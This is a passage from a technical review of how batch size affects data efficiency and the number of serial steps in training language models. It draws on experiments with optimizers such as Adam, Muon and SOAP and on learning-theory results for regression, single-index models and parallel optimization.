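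Larger batches may do harm that training loss doesn't show. Merrill and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to benchmark questions. The small-batch run did best, at 1.000 bits per byte of text, compared with 1.008 for the warmup run and 1.019 for the large-batch run (lower is better). With only one run of each kind, it is hard to tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

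More recent work at the Allen Institute takes warmup much further. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on 2.07 trillion tokens in which the batch grew in six stages from 1 million tokens to 25 million. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and it used about 3 billion of its 23 billion parameters per token. The batch reached its final size after 1.375 trillion tokens, so the last third of the data took only about 28,000 steps.

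Tao and colleagues found that knowing when to enlarge the batch does not determine how much to raise the learning rate. When they scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, the loss curve bent visibly at the later batch increases. In other internal runs, scaling it with the batch size to the power 0.53 usually gave a smoother transition, although this raises the learning rate only about 2% more with each doubling of the batch. Their example shows that such a schedule can work at this scale, but they report no matching run with a small fixed batch, so it does not show that the schedule performs as well as one.

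Increasing the batch size during training can help even if the critical batch size stays constant. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026) derives the best batch size schedule for a given learning rate schedule from a theory that treats the noise level as fixed. In this theory, noise late in a run does more damage because fewer steps remain to correct it. If the learning rate is constant for 90% of the run and then falls to zero, the best batch size starts at about half its average and ends at 2.3 times the average. If the learning rate falls linearly throughout, the best batch size is constant. In experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters, these schedules improved compute efficiency by 6–15%, but the advantage disappeared when training used only half-precision arithmetic.

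An older idea is to enlarge the batch instead of decaying the learning rate, on the theory that only the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters. Li and colleagues tested this with nine pairs of runs, matching the ratio at every step and the total data within each pair. Decaying the learning rate gave a lower loss in all nine pairs, by 0.017 to 0.743. Developers therefore cannot simply replace learning rate decay by increasing the batch size during training.

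### Batch sizes in current practice

Li and colleagues also collected the batch sizes that developers have disclosed. The table adds the critical batch size that Zhang and colleagues' law gives for each amount of data. For the largest runs, the amount of data is far outside the range of Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

| Model | Batch size (tokens) | Training data (tokens) | Critical size by the law |
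|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 32,000, rising to 3.2 million | 300 billion | 4.4 million |
| Chinchilla 70B | 1.5 million, then 3 million | 1.4 trillion | 9 million |
| Llama 3 405B | 4 million, 8 million, then 16 million | about 16 trillion | 29 million |
| Kimi K2 | 67 million | 15.5 trillion | 28 million |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | rising to 94.4 million | not listed | not calculated |

The total for Llama 3 is calculated from its schedule of about 1.2 million steps. Some developers disclose less, and the reports on Qwen3, for example, give no batch size.

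Batch sizes have grown about 30-fold since GPT-3. Kimi K2 trained on about as much text as Llama 3 but took about 230,000 steps, roughly a fifth as many.

These figures show the batch sizes developers chose, which may be above or below the critical size. The first three models used batches smaller than the law's value, while Kimi K2's was 2.4 times that value. If both the law and the noise theory's trade-off held at that scale, Kimi K2 would have needed about 50% more data than a small-batch run. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, may have accepted using more data to finish training sooner. Or the critical size for this model may have been much higher than the law implies, perhaps because of its optimizer.

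### Whether Muon raises the limit

Zhang and colleagues used Adam, and the runs behind Schaipp's formula used AdamW. Kimi K2 was trained with MuonClip, a version of the newer optimizer Muon. Adam rescales each parameter's update separately. Muon works on whole matrices of parameters and makes the update about equally large in all of a matrix's main directions. It therefore moves the parameters further in directions where the gradient is weak than plain gradient descent would.

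The most direct evidence that Muon raises the critical batch size is a 2025 study by Essential AI. Schaipp cites it as showing that Muon allows larger batches, but leaves open how switching optimizers would change the fitted law. Kimi K2 is consistent with a higher limit, but it is a single production run that differs from Llama 3 in many other ways. Li and colleagues mostly used a Muon variant, and their loss formula fitted both Muon and AdamW runs, but they were testing batch schedules and did not compare the two optimizers' critical batch sizes.

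If Muon or a later optimizer raised the critical batch size, training on a given amount of data would take fewer serial steps. Doubling the critical batch size would halve the estimate for 200 million tokens, from 1,400 steps to 700.

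## Whether small, noisy updates learn more from each example

In the trade-off between steps and data, gradient noise is only harmful. Small batches save some data because they use less of it to average out the noise. But many researchers have believed that noise also helps by steering training toward models that generalize better, meaning they do better on examples outside the training data. If noise generally had this effect, a developer with little data would need small batches, and extra chips would not help much.

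### Sharp and flat minima

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). They trained six networks to classify images or speech, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training data. Each run continued until the loss stopped improving. Both batch sizes led to nearly perfect accuracy on the training data, but the small-batch networks were more accurate on test data in all six cases, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. The gap was largest on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 categories, where accuracy was 63.1% with small batches and 57.8% with large ones.

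Test accuracy did not peak and then decline as training continued, so this was not ordinary overfitting. Keskar and colleagues looked instead at the shape of the loss around each network's final parameters. A minimum is sharp if a slight change in the parameters raises the loss a lot, and flat if it makes little difference. They searched a tiny region around each solution for the highest loss and found that the large-batch solutions were about 9 to 220 times as sharp as the small-batch ones.

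Flatness could matter because the loss on new data has a slightly different shape from the loss on training data. A small shift in a valley's walls can change the loss at a given point much more in a narrow valley than in a wide one. Keskar and colleagues proposed that gradient noise knocks the parameters out of narrow valleys but not wide ones, and that large batches produce too little noise for the parameters to escape.

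### Longer training and added regularization

A larger batch also means fewer updates in the same number of epochs. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, argued that this shortage caused the gap. They trained image classifiers with batches of 4,096 and made three changes in turn. First, they raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. Next, they changed batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values using averages over the batch, to average over groups of 128 images. Finally, they trained for as many steps as in the small-batch run. The table gives their results for a 44-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photos in ten categories.

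| Training method | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 92.83% |
| Batches of 4,096 | 86.10% |
| Higher learning rate | 89.30% |
| Adjusted normalization as well | 90.50% |
| Same number of steps as with batches of 128 as well | 93.07% |

The first two changes closed about two-thirds of the gap without extra steps, and longer training closed the rest. Keskar and colleagues had trained until the loss stopped improving, but Hoffer and colleagues found that stopping then can be too early. Continuing at a high learning rate improved the final accuracy even after the error on held-out images had leveled off.

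They also mention a problem with sharpness as an explanation. In some networks, multiplying all the weights going into a neuron by a constant and dividing the weights coming out by the same constant doesn't change the network's predictions, but it can make the minimum look arbitrarily sharp.

The full remedy saves no serial time because it takes as many steps as small-batch training, and it processes 32 times as much data. If Hoffer and colleagues were right that generalization depends on the number of updates, getting the most out of a small dataset could take a long serial run at any batch size.

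In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues reduced the number of steps as well. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 using all 50,000 images in every batch.

| Training method | Epochs | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
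| Gradient clipping as well | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Added regularization as well | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Gradient clipping limits how far a single step can move the parameters. The regularization reproduces a side effect of small batches that theorists had already worked out. To a close approximation, small-batch training with learning rate ε acts as if it were minimizing

loss + (ε/4) × average squared length of the batch gradients

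The second term is smallest when every batch's gradient is close to zero, not just the average gradient. Geiping and colleagues added this term to the full-batch loss, computing it over fixed groups of 32 images, and doubled the learning rate. Adding a similar term to small-batch training made little difference, probably because small batches already have the same effect. Two kinds of simple random noise, added to the full-batch gradient instead, gave accuracies of only 61% and 79%.

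The final full-batch run took 1/39 as many steps as the small-batch run and learned about equally well from the same images, so on this task the extra serial steps were not needed to learn well from a fixed dataset. However, the full-batch run processed ten times as much data in total, and its regularization took extra computation. Geiping and colleagues call full-batch training far less efficient than the usual method, but a developer with many chips and little data might accept the extra computation to finish sooner.

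The same settings also worked for several other image networks. But all these experiments trained classifiers on the same images many times, while developers have mostly trained large language models on each piece of text once or a few times. The debate over sharp minima is largely no longer relevant to one-pass training.

### Why one-pass training changes the question

A network that trains on the same examples many times can lower its training loss by learning quirks of those examples that do not help with new ones. Noisy updates might limit this overfitting. In one-pass training, there is no fixed training set to overfit, because every batch is a fresh sample and its gradient is, on average, the gradient of the loss on new data.

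Noise could still matter, because a neural network's loss has many valleys and noise might determine which one training ends up in. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) call this possibility a "fork in the road" in *Beyond Implicit Bias*. Their alternative is a "golden path", where small and large batches lead to much the same models and small batches only add some scatter around the path.

They tested both ideas on two image classifiers and GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. When the models trained repeatedly on small datasets, the small-batch runs eventually did better, as in the older work. In one-pass training, this advantage disappeared, and at any given step the runs with larger batches had lower loss. (One of the image classifiers trained for ten epochs on randomly altered images, to imitate one-pass training.)

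The comparison at equal steps favors large batches because they process more data per step, so it does not show that they learn more from each example. It is still evidence against a hidden benefit of noise, because such a benefit should have let some small-batch runs reach a lower loss than the large-batch runs.

Vyas and colleagues also trained GPT-2-small on batches of 64 passages for 2,880 steps, then raised the batch size to 512. The loss soon dropped sharply, then followed nearly the same curve as in a run with large batches throughout, shifted in time. If the small batches had led the model into a different valley of the loss landscape, reducing the noise should not have had this effect.

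Two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues compared the probabilities that the models assigned to each possible output. At equal loss, the period of noisy training had hardly any detectable effect on these probabilities. A model that had switched to large batches differed from one trained only with large batches about as much as two models trained only with large batches differed from each other when they started from different random parameters.

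This is good evidence against a large benefit from noise in one-pass training, but the models were small and the golden path hypothesis is not a general law. Vyas and colleagues prove only a simple version of it, for a quadratic loss, and acknowledge toy problems in which noise helps training escape bad minima. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes research on simplified networks in which noise favors simpler solutions. Merrill and colleagues' small-batch OLMo run also did slightly better on benchmarks, which would not fit the hypothesis if the difference was more than chance.

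The hypothesis also does not cover repeated data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that fairly small batches gave the lowest loss in that setting, so a developer who trains on scarce text many times to get more out of it may again need small batches and long serial runs.

### Language models trained one passage at a time

If noise neither helps nor harms the final model, then below the critical batch size, a model should learn about as much from each token with small batches as with larger ones. In experiments, though, very small batches have often done worse. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) traced much of this gap to a setting in the Adam optimizer that researchers usually leave unchanged.

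Adam keeps an average of past squared gradients to estimate the typical size of each gradient component. At every step, it multiplies the old average by a number called β2 and adds 1 − β2 times the new squared gradient. A common value is 0.95, which halves the weight of an old gradient after about 13.5 steps. Those steps cover about 6,900 passages when each batch has 512, but only 13 or 14 when each batch has one, which makes the estimate very noisy.

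Marek and colleagues propose keeping this half-life fixed in tokens instead of steps. If each batch has B passages of T tokens, the half-life t satisfies

β2^(t/(B × T)) = 1/2

To keep t the same when the batch size changes from B to B*, the new value of β2 must be

β2* = β2^(B*/B)

Cutting the batch from 512 passages to one therefore raises β2 from 0.95 to about 0.9999. To check the rule, Marek and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256. Once they adjusted β2, the small batches did as well as the large ones without any other tuning.

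They also trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens, in batches of 1 to 4,096 passages, each 512 tokens long. They tuned the settings of four optimizers separately at each batch size. All four reached their lowest loss at the smallest batch size, and the differences between them grew with batch size. But critical batch size predicts at least part of the higher loss at large batches. Under Zhang and colleagues' law, the critical size for this much data is around 460 passages, and the largest batch was about nine times that.

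The results for larger models give a clearer idea of how much data small batches save, which was little or none when a batch of one was compared with a well-tuned batch of moderate size. When Marek and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each optimizer on GPT-2-small, Adam with a batch of one only matched the loss of AdamW with a batch of 512, and it took 512 times as many steps. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, Adam did better with a batch of one, but the large-batch run used default settings from the GPT-3 paper, and better tuning might have removed the difference.

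Small batches did make training easier. With a batch of one, the 30-million-parameter model came close to its best loss across the whole range of learning rates and other Adam settings in the search, while large batches needed much more careful tuning. Small batches also made simple optimizers competitive. Plain gradient descent without momentum matched the AdamW baseline on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, although it was slightly worse than tuned AdamW on GPT-2-small. Plain gradient descent also needs much less memory than Adam because it doesn't store running averages for every parameter.

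Marek and colleagues suggest that both advantages come from the size of the steps. A large-batch run takes fewer steps, so each one has to be larger. The optimizer then has to use the gradient at one point to predict how the loss changes much further away. Better optimizers and more careful tuning would make these predictions more accurate, while small steps would work even with less accurate predictions.

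They recommend using the smallest batch that keeps the hardware fully busy. On a single chip, this can be a few thousand tokens. But each chip needs at least several hundred tokens to work efficiently, so on the large clusters that train frontier models, the smallest such batch can be many millions of tokens.

### When the best optimizer changes

The growing differences between optimizers suggest that some of the apparent disadvantage of large batches comes from using the wrong optimizer. Dang and colleagues tested this by training a language model on 1.7 billion tokens with five optimizers, retuning each one at every batch size. SOAP and Shampoo, which like Muon adjust whole matrices of parameters, performed best at different batch sizes. SOAP had the lowest loss from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch, by up to 0.012. At 2 million tokens it came third, with a loss 0.021 higher than Shampoo's.

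The differences are small, but 0.021 is twice the tolerance Merrill and colleagues used to define the critical batch size. A researcher who tested only SOAP could therefore measure a lower critical batch size than one who used the best optimizer at each batch size.

Dang and colleagues explain such reversals with a model in which the loss is quadratic and each direction has its own curvature and noise. They compare gradient descent with Newton's method, which divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature. Newton's method moves faster in flat directions, but it also amplifies the noise there. With small batches, the noise can outweigh the extra speed. Large batches average out more of the noise and leave fewer steps, so speed matters more. Dang and colleagues prove that on some problems of this kind, gradient descent does better at a batch size of one and Newton's method does better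 when a single batch contains all the data, even when each method uses its best settings.

In the same model, the best learning rate for a larger batch can differ between directions. With sign descent, it grows roughly with the square root of the batch size in directions where noise dominates, but almost in proportion to the batch size where curvature is high relative to noise.

This fits their finding that, after a mid-run increase in batch size, using small-batch updates in the sharpest 0.001% of directions removed up to 59.5% of the short-term loss gap. Using them in only the 16 sharpest directions removed up to 27%, though this had no effect at one starting point.

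A poorly suited learning rate is a more natural explanation for this result than small updates learning more from the same data. All branches of the experiment used the same text, and the small-batch updates helped. But if small batches generally extracted more information from each example, the benefit should not be so concentrated in a tiny fraction of directions.

The test does not itself provide a way to shorten training. The model still updated 16 times in the sharpest directions for every large-batch update, so the number of serial steps stayed the same. When Dang and colleagues started the test late in training, after the learning rate had begun to fall, keeping small-batch updates in the sharpest directions no longer made a significant difference.

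### Gwern's catapulting proposal

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* adopts the older idea that training must escape poor solutions, but relies on a high learning rate instead of small batches. Gwern conjectures that current models settle too quickly into solutions that depend on memorizing their data, and that people generalize better because the brain is enormous relative to the data it learns from, which lets it find simpler and more general solutions.

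The inspiration is grokking, which researchers have observed in small networks trained on simple arithmetic. Such a network first memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. After much more training, it sometimes finds a general method and starts to get the new ones right too. In Gwern's account, regularization makes the memorized solution unstable until the network is "catapulted" out of it into a broader region of better solutions.

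To get the same effect in a language model, Gwern would train one with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million carefully filtered words. The learning rate would repeatedly rise to a high level and fall again. The examples in each batch would be as varied as possible, but the proposal does not require small batches.

The essay is less clear about how long the serial run would be. Its summary suggests a test with "relatively few steps", but the main text argues that these models "inherently require long serial training with many time-steps". Gwern therefore expects large clusters to be much less useful for them than specialized chips that complete each step very quickly.

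The number of passes over the data could determine whether training takes many steps. A hundred million words is about 130 million tokens, and Zhang and colleagues' law implies about 1,100 steps for one pass over that much text. Gwern allows for several passes if there isn't enough varied text, and a hundred passes at the same batch size would take about 110,000 steps. But the law may not hold for models thousands of times larger than those used to derive it.

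Nobody has tested the proposal at this scale. Gwern calls it speculative and finds essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, or on repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate in large language models. Gwern expects such a model to perform poorly until late in training, so a failed trial would be hard to interpret. A first test that would take less compute is to train small models on arithmetic and see whether catapulting makes them improve faster on the hardest problems, even if they do worse on average.

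## What learning theory says about online and batch learning

A theorem can cover every learning rate, and sometimes every possible algorithm, whereas experiments only cover the optimizers and settings that someone has tried. But theorems are limited to problems simple enough to analyze, and those on batch size mostly concern linear regression, other convex problems and very small neural networks.

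A model's excess risk is its average loss on new data minus the lowest average loss that any setting of its parameters could reach. An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of examples it needs to bring the excess risk below a chosen target. Its serial runtime is the number of updates it must make one after another to reach the same target. The worry about serial training is that lowering sample complexity raises serial runtime.

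### Why averaging gradients costs so little

Dekel, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues proved the classical result on minibatches in *Optimal Distributed Online Prediction Using Mini-Batches* (2012). They had in mind services such as search engines, which receive inputs too fast for one processor to learn from. Their theorem applies when the loss is smooth (its slope changes gradually) and convex (so it has no valleys apart from the lowest one).

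Let D be the number of examples and σ² the variance of a single example's gradient. Let R measure the size of the region that the algorithm searches, and let K be an upper limit on the loss's curvature. For standard algorithms that update after every example,

excess risk ≤ 2R²K/D + 2Rσ/√D

The first term is the error that remains from a bad starting point, and the second comes from gradient noise. With batches of B examples, the algorithm makes only D/B updates, but the variance of each gradient falls to σ²/B. Putting these values into the formula gives

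excess risk ≤ 2R²K × B/D + 2Rσ/√D

The batch size cancels out of the noise term because the gain in accuracy per update exactly offsets the smaller number of updates. A larger batch raises only the starting-error term, which is usually tiny to begin with. The table gives the limits for a million examples when R, K and σ all equal 1.

| Batch size | Updates | Limit on excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.0020 |
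| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0022 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0040 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0220 |

The two terms are equal when B = σ√D/(RK), so the largest batch size that can be used with little loss of sample efficiency grows with the square root of the amount of data. This exponent of 0.5 is close to the 0.47 that Zhang and colleagues measured for language models, though the theorem covers much simpler problems.

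Better optimizers allow even larger batches. For accelerated gradient methods, which use a form of momentum, Dekel and colleagues give a limit on the excess risk of 4R²K × B²/D² + 4Rσ/√D. The two terms are equal when B is proportional to D to the power 3/4. In the example, this gives a batch of about 32,000, only 32 updates, and a limit of 0.008.

A live service also has to make predictions while it learns, so Dekel and colleagues measured regret, the total extra loss compared with using the best fixed parameters from the start. If the batch size grows more slowly than the square root of D, the upper limit on regret is nearly the same as for an algorithm that updates after every input. This holds even though the machines keep making predictions with old parameters while they exchange gradients. If k machines learned without communicating, the limit would be about √k times higher.

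These results are upper bounds on error, so they guarantee that moderately large batches are safe on such problems but do not prove that very large batches must do badly.

### Linear regression and the limit on the learning rate

Zhang and colleagues derived a formula for linear regression that is accurate to within constant factors in both directions. The task is to predict a number as a weighted sum of inputs when the training answers contain random noise. The algorithm is one-pass stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate γ, and it outputs the average of the parameter values from all steps.

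For a fixed amount of data, the excess risk depends on the learning rate γ and the batch size B only through their ratio, γ/B. A batch size of one is therefore statistically optimal but slow. With a learning rate of 0.0001, it has the same excess risk as a batch size of 10,000 with a learning rate of 1, but it takes 10,000 times as many steps.

The ratio γ/B matters because a run of D/B steps at learning rate γ covers a distance proportional to γD/B. Training has largely learned a direction in parameter space once the curvature in that direction, multiplied by γD/B, reaches about 1. Learning each direction also fits some noise, about σ²/D. Raising γD/B means learning more directions but fitting more noise, so an intermediate value is best. A developer can reach that value at any batch size for which training is stable at the required learning rate. The critical batch size is the one at which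 the required learning rate equals the highest stable rate.

Suppose that the directions are in order of curvature, that direction i has curvature 1/i^a, and that it contributes 1/i^b to the initial error. A large a means that curvature falls off quickly, and a large b means that most of what there is to learn lies in the first few directions. When b is greater than a,

critical batch size ≈ D^(1 − a/min(b, 2a + 1))

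With a = 2, b = 4, σ = 1 and D = 100 million examples, learning the first k directions leaves an error of about 1/k³ and noise of about k/D. The two are equal at k = 100. The hundredth direction has a curvature of 1/10,000, so learning it requires γD/B to be 10,000. If the learning rate γ cannot exceed about 1, the largest batch that allows this is 10,000, and the run takes 10,000 steps. A batch of one reaches the same excess risk, about one millionth, after 100 million steps. A batch of 1 million allows only 100 steps, enough to learn ten directions, and the error is about 1,000 times higher.

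The exponent in this example is one half. Zhang and colleagues' informal summary says the exponent is below one half, but their formula allows values up to nearly two-thirds.

The next table repeats the calculation to show how the serial run changes when a problem can be learned from less data. It keeps a = 2 and the target of one in a million but varies b, again ignoring constant factors.

| b | Directions to learn | Examples needed | Critical batch size | Steps |
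|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 10,000 | 10 billion | 100 | 100 million |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 4 | 100 | 100 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |

From the first row to the last, the data requirement falls by a factor of 100, the number of steps falls by a factor of 10,000, and the critical batch size rises. If a learner became more data-efficient because its internal features concentrated what it had to learn in a few sharply curved directions, its serial training run would get shorter.

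When b is no greater than a, however, much of what there is to learn lies in directions with so little curvature that training is still far from finished when the data runs out, and the critical batch size is one. If a = 3 and b = 2, for example, the excess risk depends only on the number of steps, so a run with batches of ten needs ten times as much data as a run with batches of one to reach the same excess risk. On problems like this, sample-efficient learning does require small batches and long serial runs.

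Language model pretraining does not look like such a problem. Zhang and colleagues found experimentally that its critical batch size grows with the amount of data, which would not happen if it were. In their formula, an exponent of 0.47 means that a is about 53% of b. This is only an analogy, since a transformer is not a linear regression, but it is the best available hint about which case applies.

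Colomban, Bach and Schaipp (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features*, reached a similar conclusion for a procedure closer to current practice. They lower the learning rate at the end of the run and use the final parameters instead of an average. Up to a critical batch size, the best achievable excess risk again depends only on the amount of data, which is the batch size times the number of steps. For a fixed amount of data, the best learning rate rises in proportion to the batch size, which agrees with the ratio in Zhang and colleagues' theorem.

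To get exact formulas, Colomban and colleagues assume that each example carries information about only one direction. Their theorem applies to a fixed batch size and a very long run, and they describe the critical batch size as a heuristic extrapolation. The formulas may not be accurate until after more than 100,000 steps.

### Momentum and the cost of a shorter run

The strongest theoretical case for a trade-off between data and serial steps comes from work on momentum. Morwani, Meterez and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Efficiency and Serial Runtime Tradeoffs for Stochastic Momentum Methods*, compared plain stochastic gradient descent with two methods that keep a running average of past gradients:

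running average = β × old average + (1 − β) × new gradient

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × (running average + ζ × new gradient)

Setting ζ to zero gives heavy ball, the classic form of momentum. A positive ζ gives the newest gradient extra weight, and the method is then called accelerated SGD. Several optimizers used for language models, including Schedule-Free and AdEMAMix, are closely related to accelerated SGD.

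Morwani and colleagues studied one-pass linear regression with noiseless labels and derived, for each batch size, a limit on how fast the error can shrink even with the best settings. Because each example is used only once, the total number of gradients a method computes equals the number of examples it needs. The next table gives these limits for 10,000 parameters whose curvatures fall off as 1/i², ignoring constant factors.

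| Method | Batch size | Minimum steps | Minimum examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 1 | 100 million | 100 million |
| Heavy ball | 1 | 100 million | 100 million |
| Heavy ball | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Accelerated SGD | 1 | 215,000 | 215,000 |
| Accelerated SGD | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |

Heavy ball doesn't need less data than plain SGD, but its batch can grow to 10,000 before it starts to waste data. Plain SGD starts wasting data on this problem almost as soon as the batch grows. Shallue and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments with momentum.

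Accelerated SGD saves the most data at a batch size of one. Reducing the batch from 100 to 1 lowers the minimum amount of data by a factor of 4.6 and raises the minimum number of steps by a factor of 21.5. In the gradient noise theory, reducing the batch below the critical size cuts the data needed by at most a factor of two. The potential saving with accelerated SGD has no such fixed limit because it grows with the number of parameters. Morwani and colleagues conclude that accelerated SGD can reach a lower final loss if the developer accepts a smaller batch and a longer serial run.

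The more data-efficient method doesn't have to take longer. With a batch of 100, the limits for accelerated SGD allow it to take as few steps as heavy ball's fastest run while using a hundredth of the data. Only the last part of the data saving requires a longer serial run. When curvature falls off more slowly across directions, the two methods perform about equally well, so choosing between them involves little trade-off between data and serial steps.

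Even the last part of the saving is not fully proved, because Morwani and colleagues' limits might not be achievable. Chen, Ding and Fang (2026), in *Accelerating Single-Pass SGD for Generalized Linear Prediction*, review what accelerated methods can provably do with one new example per step. For linear regression, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of examples that is enough to reach an excess risk of ε is

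plain SGD: κ + s/ε

with acceleration: √(κκ̃) + s/ε

Here s measures the noise that remains even with the best parameters, and κ is large when some directions have much less curvature than others. The quantity κ̃ is never larger than κ, and it is roughly the number of parameters when the inputs are normally distributed. In the example with 10,000 parameters, √(κκ̃) is about 1 million examples, the same as the minimum for accelerated SGD with a batch of 100. Together, the theorems therefore leave open whether a batch of one needs only 215,000 examples or about as many as a batch of 100.

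Simulations by Morwani and colleagues are evidence of a trade-off between data and training steps. On a synthetic regression problem with 50,000 parameters and the same pattern of curvature, accelerated SGD used the least data at small batch sizes. Larger batches took fewer steps but lost some of that advantage.

Noise in the data would shrink the trade-off, because acceleration reduces only the term for the initial error, not the noise term s/ε. If the answers in the example had noise with a variance of 1 and the target excess risk was 0.001, the noise term alone would be about 10 million examples. Choosing a batch of 1 instead of 100 could then save less than a tenth of the total. Chen and colleagues extend acceleration to a broader family of problems, including logistic regression, where noise sets a similar minimum on the data required.

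### Finding a hidden direction

Linear regression has a convex loss, while the loss of a neural network has many valleys and flat regions. Theorists often turn next to the single-index model. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and the answer depends only on the input's component along one hidden direction, which the learner has to find. Its initial guess is almost unrelated to that direction, so the gradient contains very little signal at the start.

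*Online Learning and Information Exponents* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) studies how far larger batches can shorten one-pass training on such problems. The difficulty depends on the information exponent ℓ, which is higher when the early signal is fainter. When ℓ is 3 or more, training on one example at a time needs about d^(ℓ−1) examples before the guess clearly correlates with the hidden direction. Using larger batches, up to d^(ℓ/2) examples, reduces the number of steps proportionally without increasing the total data needed.

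With d = 1,000 and ℓ = 3, this means about a million examples in total, batches of up to about 32,000 and a run of about 32 steps. Larger batches don't help plain SGD any further, because the gradient also contains terms that depend on the network's own output, which push the network's guess away from the hidden direction. Arnaboldi and colleagues removed those terms by switching to the correlation loss, which rewards agreement between the network's output and the right answer. This raised the useful batch size to about d^(ℓ−1), or a million in the example, and the number of steps then grows only as a power of log d. The proofs cover a single artificial neuron, and the simulations include somewhat larger networks.

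Under this theory, harder problems need more data but allow larger batches. Changing the loss function removed a limit on parallelism that had seemed inherent to the problem.

*Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines whether using the whole dataset at every step can reduce the amount of unique data needed. It studies a case with ℓ = 2, in which the answer is the square of the input's component along the hidden direction. No method can solve this problem with fewer than about d examples, and an earlier lower bound shows that one-pass SGD needs about d log d.

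Using the full batch does not help when the loss is the correlation loss and the activation is an ordinary squaring function. Kovačević and colleagues prove that if the number of examples is well below d log d, full-batch training converges to a direction almost unrelated to the right one. A few examples with extremely large answers dominate the average gradient and obscure the signal. More steps cannot fix this, because the result holds even with unlimited training time.

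If the squaring function instead levels off above some threshold, so that no answer can be extremely large, full-batch training needs only about d examples to get close to the hidden direction. The d log d lower bound for one-pass SGD still applies. With a squared-error loss and small starting parameters, full-batch training also recovers the direction exactly, in a number of steps proportional to log d.

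In this problem, the learner needs to follow the gradient for a time proportional to log d before the weak initial signal becomes strong. One-pass SGD needs new examples throughout, while full-batch training can reuse the same d examples about log d times. Both process about d log d examples in total, counting repeats, but full-batch training is more sample-efficient because it needs fewer unique examples. It also takes far fewer serial steps than one-pass SGD with a batch size of one, because it can process all d examples in parallel at each step.

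The benefit is modest. For d = 1 million, log d is about 14, so the saving is roughly 14-fold before constant factors, which could be large. In one set of simulations, the learning rate was about 0.0016, so the number of steps was many times log d. The lower bound for one-pass SGD also assumes a learning rate of at most about 1/d, and Kovačević and colleagues note that ruling out every batch size and learning rate schedule would be difficult. Earlier theorems had shown that repeated passes can reduce the data needed for hard linear regression problems, and the new result extends this to a non-convex problem in which the learner has to discover a feature.

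### When parallel queries do not help

Even with an infinitely large batch, training takes some minimum number of steps. For some problems, extra chips cannot reduce that minimum, even by computing gradients at thousands of different parameter settings at once.

In the standard theoretical model, an algorithm has to find the minimum of an unknown function. In each round, it chooses many points, and it must choose them all before it learns the function's exact value and slope at any of them. Theorists count only the number of rounds, not the work done within each one.

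Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, proved that parallel queries can be nearly useless for convex functions with sharp corners. Let n be the number of parameters. Even if the number of queries per round is as large as any fixed power of n, there are functions for which the error after r rounds is still at least about

(maximum slope × width of the search region) / (2√(r + 1))

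provided that r is well below the cube root of n. An ordinary algorithm that makes one query per round already achieves this rate. To halve the error, any algorithm needs about four times as many rounds, however many queries it makes in each. Nemirovski had proved a similar result in 1994 for a different measure of distance, and *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (2019) takes up the same subject.

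The proof uses functions that reveal their information in stages. It divides the parameters into r + 1 blocks, each with a hidden pattern of plus and minus signs. Each block's score depends on how its parameters line up with its pattern, and the function's value is the highest score. A small offset keeps the first block's score highest until the algorithm has learned the first pattern, so until then almost every query returns information about only the first block. Nearly all random guesses at the later patterns give about the same score, so making more guesses does not help. Each round reveals about one pattern, so after r rounds the last one is still unknown.

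*Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (Diakonikolas and Guzmán, 2018) extends the lower bounds to many other convex settings. In these settings, a polynomial number of queries per round cannot reduce the number of rounds to a power of the logarithm of what a sequential algorithm needs. *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) proves a similar result for nonconvex functions whose downward curvature is limited, where the goal is only to find a point at which the function is nearly flat. In sufficiently high dimensions, parallel queries do not improve the rate, and finding a point twice as flat takes 16 times as many rounds.

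How much parallel queries help depends on the number of dimensions. Liu shows that they help for functions of a single variable, because they can divide an interval into many parts at once. Narrowing an interval by a factor of a million takes about 20 rounds with one query per round but only two with 999. With many variables, there are too many directions to cover this way.

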